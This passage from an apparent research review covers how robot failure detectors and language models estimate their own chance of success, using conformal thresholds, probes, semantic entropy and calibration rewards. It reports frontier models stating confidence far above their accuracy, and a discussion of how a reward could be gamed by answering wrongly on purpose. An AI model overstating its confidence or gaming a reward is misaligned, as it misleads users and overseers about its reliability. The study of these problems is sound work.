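This is a squared Mahalanobis distance. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features varied little in the demonstrations. The policies produce a plan by refining random noise, so their features would vary even if the image stayed the same. The detector removes this variation by reading the features for one fixed noise sample.

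VLA-FAIL's other score compares successive plans. If the robot executes the first $R$ of $H$ planned movements, the remaining $H - R$ cover the same moments as the start of the next plan. The detector averages the disagreement between the two plans over these moments $i$ and over the three directions of space $j$:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{3(H-R)} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \sum_{i=1}^{H-R} \frac{\left|a^{\text{old}}_{R+i,\,j} - a^{\text{new}}_{i,\,j}\right|}{v_j}.$$

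Here $a$ is the planned position of the robot's hand, and $v_j$ is the distance that the new plan covers in direction $j$. This distance has a minimum value so that a robot standing still does not set off the alarm. A disagreement of 2 cm counts as 0.2 if the hand is about to travel 10 cm, but as 1 if it is about to travel 2 cm, when precision probably matters more. Successful robots sometimes change their plans, so the detector smooths this score by keeping 90% of the old value at each update. It raises an alarm when either score passes its threshold.

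Progress Probes, which Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, describe, use successful runs to learn how much of a task remains. These labels cost nothing. At time $t$ in a successful demonstration of length $T$, the share of the task still to do is $1 - t/T$. A linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the internal features $z_t$ plus a constant, learns to predict this share. The alarm score is the difference between the probe's reading and the share that should remain if the run were of average length $\bar{T}$:

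$$s_t = (w^\top z_t + b) - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\bar{T}}\right).$$

Suppose successful runs take 20 seconds on average. After 10 seconds, half of the task should remain. If the probe reads 80% remaining, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the robot is falling behind.

Under this formula, the expected share after 30 seconds is −50%, so the score is 0.5 even if the probe indicates that nothing remains to be done. A long enough run will therefore set off the alarm regardless of the features. Failed runs usually continue until a time limit, so part of the detector's success may come from elapsed time alone. A monitor that used only elapsed time would be a good baseline for measuring that part.

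### How many failures they catch, and when

All three detectors set their thresholds from successful runs using conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting false alarms on new runs that resemble the earlier ones. SAFE's threshold changes during the run, but VLA-FAIL keeps its thresholds constant because some of its tasks vary greatly in length.

In their real-robot tests, Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold from only 20 successful runs and aimed for false alarms in at most 5% of successes. With so few runs, the threshold is in effect the highest of the 20 scores, so one run with an unusually high score can make a detector miss nearly all failures. On a block task with the policy $\pi_{0.5}$, the feature distance ranked failures above successes fairly well, but at its threshold it caught only 3% of the failures. Raising an alarm when either score is high also combines the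 false alarms of both, and on a drawer task with the same policy, a third of the successful runs set off VLA-FAIL.

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE in simulation on several policies. Its two versions averaged an AUROC of 0.81 and 0.82 on tasks the detector was trained on, and 0.78 and 0.77 on new tasks. The best alternative, which measures whether the current features are closer to stored features from successes or from failures, scored 0.81 on training tasks and 0.74 on new ones. Some policies assign probabilities to their own actions, and detectors that used only these probabilities scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on new tasks, not much better than chance. On a real robot arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, the simpler version of SAFE again did best.

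Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their probe with SAFE on six simulated tasks, using $\pi_{0.5}$ and 600 test runs, half of them failures. They trained the probe only on successful demonstrations, but trained SAFE on 300 failures as well. They also tested Robometer, a four-billion-parameter model that judges progress from video, after training it further on the same successes and failures. The columns for failures caught show results when false alarms are allowed in 5% of successful runs.

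| | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Time per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0.909 | 0.900 | 19% | 64% | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE, simple version | 0.930 | 0.896 | 8% | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE, recurrent version | 0.923 | 0.859 | 37% | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| Robometer | 0.922 | not tested | 34% | 72% | 550 ms |

For whole runs, the probe does about as well as detectors trained on failures. It is weaker at telling individual moments after a failure from normal operation, scoring 0.788 on familiar tasks against 0.894 for the simple version of SAFE. Its speed advantage over Robometer is important because a robot arm can do a lot of damage in half a second, but its advantage over SAFE hardly matters, since $\pi_{0.5}$ itself needs about 77 ms to produce a plan on a fast graphics card.

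Much of what researchers call failure prediction is quick detection of failures that have already happened. The detectors' AUROC scores look much better than their timing. Halfway through a run, the best detector in the table had caught little more than a third of the failures. On average, the probe raised its alarm after 60% of the run and the two versions of SAFE after 75% and 53%. These figures do not show how long the robot had left before it failed. Gu and colleagues marked when a person would have judged that the robot had failed or needed help, and they report that SAFE can sometimes raise its alarm earlier. In their examples from the real robot, though, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

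VLA-FAIL's published scores aren't comparable with those of SAFE or the probe because they come from different tasks and use a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure summarises how many failures a detector catches and how many of its alarms are right, and a perfect score is 1. Seligmann and colleagues ran two policies on six real tasks, with about 80 runs each. Plan consistency worked best when a failing robot made jerky movements, and scored 0.95 against 0.73 for the feature distance on the block task with $\pi_{0.5}$. The feature distance was better when the robot kept repeating a failed action, and it usually reacted earlier because it needs no smoothing. At the chosen thresholds, the two methods together caught every failure of X-VLA on a kitchen task but only a third of the failures of $\pi_{0.5}$ on a task with a mixer. The combination added 1 to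 3 ms to each plan, after about an hour of one-off processing of the demonstrations.

### Where the predictors break

A detector that treats anything unusual as a failure will reject unusual successes. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested one such detector, FAIL-Detect, which learns the typical distribution of the policy's features. Its AUROC was 0.904 on familiar tasks but 0.634 on new ones, probably because the features are unusual on a new task even when the robot does it well. VLA-FAIL's feature distance carries the same risk, which is one reason it is presented as a tool for policies already adapted to their tasks. Progress Probes have a related weakness with slow successes, because a robot that drops a spoon, picks it up and finishes late may look just like one that is stuck.

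VLA-FAIL can miss confident errors. If a policy ignores its instruction and smoothly picks up the wrong object, its features may be familiar and its plans consistent, so neither of VLA-FAIL's scores rises. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge this and give another example, a robot that confidently stops too early. They suggest adding a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is following the instruction.

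Some failures also leave little trace in the policy's features. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' real tasks was to pour coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. Spilt beans take up a small part of the image, and beans can spill even when the movements are normal. The probe's AUROC was 0.26, so it usually gave higher alarm scores to good moments than to bad ones. Strangely, probes trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on this one. With only ten successes and ten failures per task, I would not rely much on either number.

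The same small sample makes the overall ranking on the real robot uncertain. The paper reports an average across the six tasks of 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, but a plain average of its per-task scores is 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect. On new tasks, the reported averages match the per-task scores, and the probe leads 0.81 to 0.69.

SAFE depends on new failures resembling old ones. The tests on new tasks only partly support this assumption, because a robot can miss a grasp in much the same way whether it is reaching for a cup or a carrot. A harder test would leave one type of failure, such as dropped objects, out of the training data and check whether the detector still recognises it. SAFE can do poorly even on the easier test. On Bhardwaj and colleagues' real robot, its two versions scored 0.60 and 0.51 on new tasks, far below their results in simulation.

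Collecting more failures would help, but failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to produce. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that watches a robot through cameras and has to recognise both the current phase of a task and any failure. Increasing the number of labelled runs from 52 to 100 raised its accuracy at naming the phase only from 93.1% to 93.6%, but raised its average precision on failures, another summary of precision and recall, from 45.9% to 72.0%. Ordinary runs contain many examples of every phase but few of failure, so a monitor can seem well trained well before it can detect failures reliably.

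### Whether the estimate is the system's own

RoboMonitor receives only the instruction and the camera images, with no access to the robot's controller. In 40 live runs on a two-armed robot it caught 15 of 18 failures, and in 40 simulated runs it caught 11 of 12, without triggering any unnecessary recoveries. Each reading takes 180 to 200 ms. A detector that reads a policy's features is much faster, but speed alone isn't enough to count its output as the system's own estimate.

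The forest drone's predictor also works from images alone. It is tied to the drone by its training labels, which record the mistakes of one particular piece of software. Anyone with the same images and the same record of mistakes could build an identical predictor and run it on another computer. It counts as self-assessment only because the team built it into the drone. It has no privileged knowledge, meaning information about a system's own success that an outside observer of the same task lacks.

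Detectors that read internal features might have access to such knowledge. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide some evidence on this by training the same kind of probe on the features of PaliGemma, the vision-language model that $\pi_{0.5}$ was built from. PaliGemma can process the same images but has never learned to control a robot. Its features gave an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.93 for those of $\pi_{0.5}$, so most of the signal was available from a model that had no part in the robot's actions.

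Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to training on robot actions. They may be right, but such training would not make the knowledge privileged. $\pi_{0.5}$ had also trained on thousands of demonstrations of these tasks, so its features could be better because it had more relevant experience. The probe also mainly reads the part of the policy that processes images and language, not the part that generates the movements. A better test would be to show the images from one policy's run to a second policy with the same training data, and probe the second policy's features. If those features predicted the first policy's failures equally well, the probe's advantage would come from expertise in the task rather than access to the acting system.

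## How language models estimate whether they will succeed

A robot gets one attempt at pouring a bowl of coffee beans, so its failure detector has to assess that attempt as it happens. A language model can answer the same question ten times, and a program can compare the answers. The model also computes a probability for every word it writes, and a user can ask it how likely it is to be right. These signals require very different amounts of computation, and some are available only after the model has written an answer.

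### Judging an answer and predicting one

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguished a model's ability to judge a finished answer from its ability to predict success before answering. They worked at Anthropic and studied models with up to 52 billion parameters, which was large at the time.

One study tested a model's judgement by showing it a question with its own answer and asking whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "true". With no examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question improved its judgement of short answers, but helped less with computer code and long maths solutions.

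"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes a model with a small extra output, trained to estimate before the model answers a question the probability that "I know", or P(IK). The training data came from 30 sampled answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know", so the best possible prediction was two-thirds. P(IK) therefore estimates competence, which can be high without any knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random.

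The table shows how well P(IK) worked for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four kinds of question together.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four kinds | Brier score, four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
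| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Calibration suffered more than discrimination when the questions changed. The trivia-trained predictor ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of a predictor trained on arithmetic. When the task was to predict the last word of a passage, it gave low probabilities of success throughout. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

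P(IK) also rose when the researchers added a relevant source text to a trivia question or a useful hint to a maths problem. It should rise in these cases, because a model's competence depends partly on the text in its context.

### Word probabilities and repeated answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. The average or lowest probability in an answer is a signal of whether the model will succeed. This signal requires no extra computing, though companies often don't give users access to the probabilities.

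A token can have a low probability just because there are many ways to phrase the same thing. Models that reason in writing before they answer have the opposite problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer get high probabilities whether or not it is right. On maths problems, this signal had an AUROC of only 0.52. Training on human ratings can also distort the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that it made a model look badly miscalibrated, although flattening all its probabilities by one fixed setting mostly corrected this on three tests.

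Another approach is to sample several answers and measure how often they agree. If four out of five attempts at a sum give 42, the agreement is 80%. Counting works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but measuring agreement between free-text answers requires a way to recognise when different wordings mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy provides one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the example of a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes names KRAS G12D instead. Suppose it gives these five answers:

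- KRAS G12C.
- Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C.
- The target is the G12C mutant of KRAS.
- KRAS G12D.
- Its target is KRAS G12D.

A second language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. If so, they go into the same cluster. Here that leaves one cluster with three answers and one with two, so their shares $p_c$ are 0.6 and 0.4. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67.$$

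Five answers with one meaning would give an entropy of 0, and five different meanings would give $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. A program that compared only the wording would treat all five answers as different and compute 1.61, however well their meanings agreed. Entropy also depends on how the minority is split. If the last two answers had named different wrong proteins, agreement with the most common answer would still be 60%, but the entropy would rise to 0.95.

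This discrete version of the method needs only the text of the answers. The full version weights each cluster by the token probabilities and performs about as well. Neither version gives a probability of success, so a user has to choose a cut-off or use recorded outcomes to fit a conversion from scores to probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the full version on trivia, science, general knowledge and simple maths, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). The method takes considerable computation because it Samples ten answers per question and then compares them. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a substitute that takes less computation by estimating semantic entropy from a model's internal activity.

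The clustering can wrongly separate compatible answers. When asked for the launch date of a television service, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in different clusters and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Repeated sampling also can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as repeating a popular myth it has learned. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With five samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while probes that read the model's internal activity scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

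### Asking about effort and ability

Asking a model for its confidence takes a few extra tokens and works with any model, including those whose internals are private. The stated confidence is usually too high. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) looked for a better question to ask.

Twelve models answered items from 38 tasks and, after each answer, gave seven ratings from 1 to 10. The rating questions came from psychological research on how people appraise a situation. Three concerned competence: the effort involved, the model's understanding of the task and its ability to do it. Another three concerned feelings and goals, such as how pleasant the task was. The models rated their confidence last so that it would not influence the other ratings.

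Models' ratings of effort and ability usually predicted success better than their confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 10.1 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) for commercial models and 8.4 points for open ones. On harder tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These averages are somewhat inflated because the best of several ratings was chosen after the results were known. But effort also tended to add the most information when combined with confidence in a single predictor, which is harder to explain by chance. Ratings of feelings added very little.

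Effort ratings predicted success best on tasks that require reasoning, while ratings of ability or confidence worked better on tasks that require recalling a fact. This makes sense, since recalling a wrong fact takes no more work than recalling the right one. Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings, although the researchers had to rescale them before treating them as probabilities.

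The ratings can also help a model decide whether to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of the harder items right when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain after considering its confidence, 35.2% of the answers it gave were right, and this rose to 39.4% when it considered effort instead of confidence. Abstaining more often can by itself raise accuracy on the remaining answers, but a score that also penalises needless abstention improved too, from 0.49 to 0.59. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings also carried information about its chances, but it failed to act on them, and its accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.0% when it considered effort.

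### Reading the model's internal activity

Probes work for language models much as they do for robot policies. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's internal activity after it had read a question but before it answered. They trained a linear probe on this activity to predict whether the answer would be right. In open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a probe trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions, and it did better than the models' own stated predictions.

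A probe takes almost no compute to run, but someone has to collect graded answers to train it, and it may not work on a different subject. Farquhar and colleagues built a similar predictor, which had an average AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

Long reasoning also makes success harder to predict. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model whose users can set how long it reasons. At the high setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 when predicting whether the majority of five answers would be right. A small neural network reading the same activity reached 0.76, so the activity still held some information that the linear probe missed. But when predicting the exact success rate, the neural network deteriorated even more than the linear probe. A plausible reason is that, with long reasoning, much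 of what decides success happens after the probe takes its measurement.

### Training a model to solve or delegate

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six open models to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. The models came from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families and had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

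Models did not decide well whether to solve a problem when they were prompted to do so without any training. On 490 maths problems, every model prompted this way, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to solve more problems than it got right. Some chose to solve nearly all 490.

The training labels were based on the model's own results over five attempts at each question. A maths question was labelled "solve" if the model answered it correctly at least once. The science questions had about ten options each, so under the same rule, pure guessing would have earned that label for 41% of them. Science questions therefore needed at least three correct answers, which guessing would produce less than 1% of the time.

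These rules determine what the model learns to predict. If its chance of solving a maths problem in one attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in five is

$$1 - (1-p)^5,$$

which exceeds one half as soon as $p$ is above about 13%. A model that learned the maths labels perfectly would choose to solve many problems that it usually gets wrong. That is fine if somebody can check five answers and keep the right one, but it is far too lenient for a user who wants a single reliable answer. Stricter labels are possible, and the method worked about equally well when the team required three correct answers for maths too.

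The researchers compared two ways of training on these labels. One was supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce a target text. In the simplest version, the target was only the label. In two others, it began with a rationale, written either by the model itself or by a much larger one. In both cases, the model writing the rationale had already seen the label, so it was justifying a known conclusion.

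In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own rationale and decision, and receives a reward of +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The model responds to each question 16 times, and training scores each response by subtracting the average reward of the 16 from its reward and dividing by their standard deviation. If the label is "delegate" and only 4 of the 16 responses choose that, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct response scores $(1 + 0.5)/0.87 \approx 1.7$ and each wrong one scores about −0.6. Training then makes responses like those with positive scores more likely.

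If all 16 responses to a question agree, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. This was a serious problem because the Qwen3 models initially chose "solve" almost every time. The team therefore started with a warm-up on questions where the responses disagreed. For the 4-billion-parameter model, these made up only 183 of 2,260 maths questions. Without the warm-up, the 8-billion-parameter model still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test problems after training.

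### When the training changes the ability

The labels describe the model as it was before training. Training changes the same network that has to solve the problems, so the labels can become outdated while the model is learning them. For example, a model might solve a problem in four of five attempts before training, then always fail it afterwards because training damaged its maths ability. Choosing "solve" would still match the label, but it would now be the wrong decision.

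Yang and colleagues therefore had each trained model attempt the test questions again, and graded its decisions against the new results. Their main score, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for the two decisions, and a perfect score is 1. Each F1 score combines precision (how often the decision was right when the model made it) and recall (the share of cases calling for that decision in which the model made it). A model that always chose "solve" would get roughly 0.4 on most of these tests. The table gives averages over the six models, with the share of their original accuracy that they kept.

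| Training | Maths, macro-F1 | Maths accuracy kept | Science, macro-F1 | Science accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Bare labels | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.39 | 19.9% |
| Model's own rationales | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| Larger model's rationales | 0.71 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

Individual models varied widely around the 33.7% average. Four kept between 2% and 13% of their maths accuracy after training on bare labels, while the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters kept 89% and 84%. These two Qwen3 models also chose almost as well after this training as they did after reinforcement learning. The other four may have learned to answer any maths problem with a single word, which would ruin their solutions without erasing what they had learned about maths. On science, all six models lost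 more than half of their accuracy.

Measurements during training show that the labels went out of date. As the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on bare science labels, its decisions matched the original labels more and more closely. But its science accuracy collapsed after the first pass through the data, and its decisions matched its actual ability less and less. A researcher who checked only the original labels would have thought the training was going well.

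The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the reinforcement learning runs, which could account for some of the damage. Yang and colleagues therefore tried gentler supervised methods on two of the models. One trained only a small set of added weights, and another mixed in ordinary problem-solving examples. They also tried a probe, which leaves the model unchanged. Several of these preserved nearly all the maths accuracy, but the best of them scored 0.73 and 0.75 on the two models, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning. On science, reinforcement learning had a much smaller lead, scoring 0.66 and 0.67 against 0.60 and 0.65.

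A model could also keep the same average accuracy while learning to solve some problems and losing the ability to solve others. The researchers checked for this by comparing the five-attempt labels for maths and coding problems before and after reinforcement learning. About 4.5% of the labels changed. Measuring an unchanged model twice would have changed about 5.4% by chance, so there was no sign that training had altered which problems the model could solve.

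The maths test mixes school problems with competition problems, and a model could score well just by telling them apart. When the team shuffled each model's decisions among problems from the same source, macro-F1 fell by 3 to 10 points. The drop shows that the models could distinguish problems within a source, but because it was small, much of their improvement may have come from recognising how hard each source is. On Omni-MATH, a separate collection of competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.67. It chose to solve 91% of the easiest problems and 6% of the hardest.

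Yang and colleagues also compared the trained decision with signals that require no training. They set the cut-off for each of these signals on separate questions. All scores below are macro-F1.

| Signal | What the model must write first | Qwen3-4B maths | Qwen3-4B science | OLMo2-7B maths | OLMo2-7B science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it can answer | Nothing | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
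| Average token probability | One answer | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| P(True) | One answer | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Stated confidence | One answer | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Agreement | Five answers | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | Five answers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning | A short rationale | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Reinforcement learning did best on maths, but on science, having the model answer five times and counting how many answers agreed worked better. Agreement probably has a built-in advantage on science, because a question is labelled "solve" only if most attempts give the same correct option. The trained decision takes much less computation. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters needed about 151 tokens, or 0.4 seconds, to decide on each maths problem without solving it first.

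### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues train models to reason in writing about what might be wrong with an answer, then state the probability that it is correct. Each user can then set their own threshold for delegating a task, whereas a model that only chooses between solving and delegating has a threshold built in.

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by overstating its confidence. The team's method, called RLCR, subtracts a Brier penalty. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

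$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

It might seem that a model could exploit this by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which avoids the penalty entirely. With the Brier penalty alone, that would indeed be a perfect strategy. The reward for correctness removes the temptation. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

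Expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns 0.

Some other proper scoring rules would not work here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, so the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

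The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The table also includes the average over six other datasets.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
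|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training with the ordinary reward, the model's confidence no longer distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. It was wrong on 37% of questions, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. RLCR fixed this but lowered accuracy by about one point. The separate classifier, a second model of the same size trained to judge the first one's answers, did nearly as well as RLCR on the original questions.

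Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still only 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip that reasoning, and it then used fewer than half as many tokens.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. On such questions the model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers. In a second experiment, on maths, RLCR was no better calibrated than the separate classifier and was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78. A short round of supervised training before RLCR closed that gap, but here too the model lost some ability, and its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combined reward and also aims to improve calibration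 without losing much accuracy.

### What is known about frontier models

The results on training for self-assessment come mostly from open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't retrain the strongest commercial models, so they mainly study those models' stated confidence.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some tested spatial reasoning or precise calculation, and others were nearly impossible, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that anyone could get by guessing at random and stating 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

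A low Brier score doesn't by itself prove good calibration, because the score also depends on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 is lower, so its confidence must have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 to 0.117 when its reasoning effort was raised from low to standard, but did not improve further at the high setting. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also improved on their predecessors. When they judged whether a text was faithful to its source, their verdicts matched their stated confidence more closely. This consistency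 is useful, but it does not guarantee that the verdicts are correct.

Newer models can still be badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that answer questions by working through evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried.

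The gap was far wider on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model estimated its probability of settling each one, then tried to prove or disprove them all. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs.

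The forecasts were still useful for choosing where to start. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. That ranking is uncertain because there were only nine successes, five of them from two groups of closely related problems. The model often seemed to treat a promising first step as most of a proof. Its only forecast of 90% was for a problem that it reduced to a set of inequalities but could not prove.

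The selection of conjectures probably made the model's overconfidence look worse. The model picked conjectures it thought it could solve, so the list will contain a disproportionate number whose difficulty it had underestimated. Testing it on a list chosen by mathematicians, with forecasts below 50% allowed, would show how much of the gap between forecasts and results remains. On the other hand, the extra time may have made the overconfidence look smaller, because the forecasts were for one or two focused sessions per problem, while the actual attempts ran for nearly three weeks with no fixed limit on any one conjecture.

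## Revising the estimate while a task is under way

An estimate made before a task can use only what the system knows at the start. A robot may set out on a clear route and then find debris across it, and a coding model may discover that a small bug affects a dozen files. Bayesian updating can revise a route's estimated reliability between trips, but during a task, a system must work out whether its latest observation changes its chance of finishing the task.

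A system could recompute its whole estimate at every step, but that can be very slow. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, measured the time this takes for a small wheeled robot in simulation. To estimate its chance of reaching a goal within 60 seconds of driving, the robot simulated ten drives from its present position, which took about 46 seconds. Comparing a new observation with an existing prediction took 0.003 seconds. Their method, event-triggered self-assessment, makes this comparison every second and repeats the simulations only when the observation is surprising given the prediction.

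### What counts as a surprise

The drives that the robot simulates before setting out also predict where it should be at each second. The surprise index of an observed position $o$ is the total probability of all the positions that the prediction $p$ makes less likely than $o$:

$$SI(o) = \int_{p(x) < p(o)} p(x)\,dx.$$

The index runs from 0 (very surprising) to 1 (not surprising). Suppose the robot is predicted to be 3 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The index is 0.62 if the robot is actually at 2.5 metres, and 0.046 if it is only at 1 metre.

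The robot computes the index for each of its three coordinates. If the lowest value is below a threshold, such as 0.05, the robot simulates ten new drives from its current position, taking into account any obstacles it has detected since the start, and reports its new confidence. The new drives replace the old predictions, so a delay that the robot has already accounted for doesn't keep triggering new simulations.

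In simulation, the index averaged 0.88 when the robot's model included a rough patch that would slow it down, 0.16 when the model omitted the same patch, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the path. The index therefore measures how well the model fits the world rather than how hard the task is. If the model already accounts for a rough road, the robot's confidence can be low while the index stays high.

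The value of 0.88 is suspiciously high. If the predictions had been exactly right, the index for one coordinate would have averaged 0.5, and the lowest of three would have averaged no more than that. The predicted positions must have been more spread out than the real ones, which prevents false alarms but can also let small problems go unnoticed.

A higher threshold makes the robot reassess itself more often. The team tested seven thresholds from 0 to 1 and found that higher ones took more computing time but brought the reported confidence closer to what the robot would have reported by rerunning the simulations at every step. This comparison shows that occasional reassessment can produce confidence reports similar to those from constant reassessment, but not that either method predicts success correctly.

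An earlier experiment by Conlon and colleagues comes closer to testing that. A simulated robot had to choose one of three delivery sites on a map with craters and dust zones. When the map was accurate, assessing once at the start led to as many deliveries as event-triggered reassessment, and both did better than choosing at random. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge, reassessment led to significantly more deliveries than the single assessment. In another test, the robot's confidence rose when obstacles disappeared, so the method can also detect that a task has become easier.

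### When the model stays wrong

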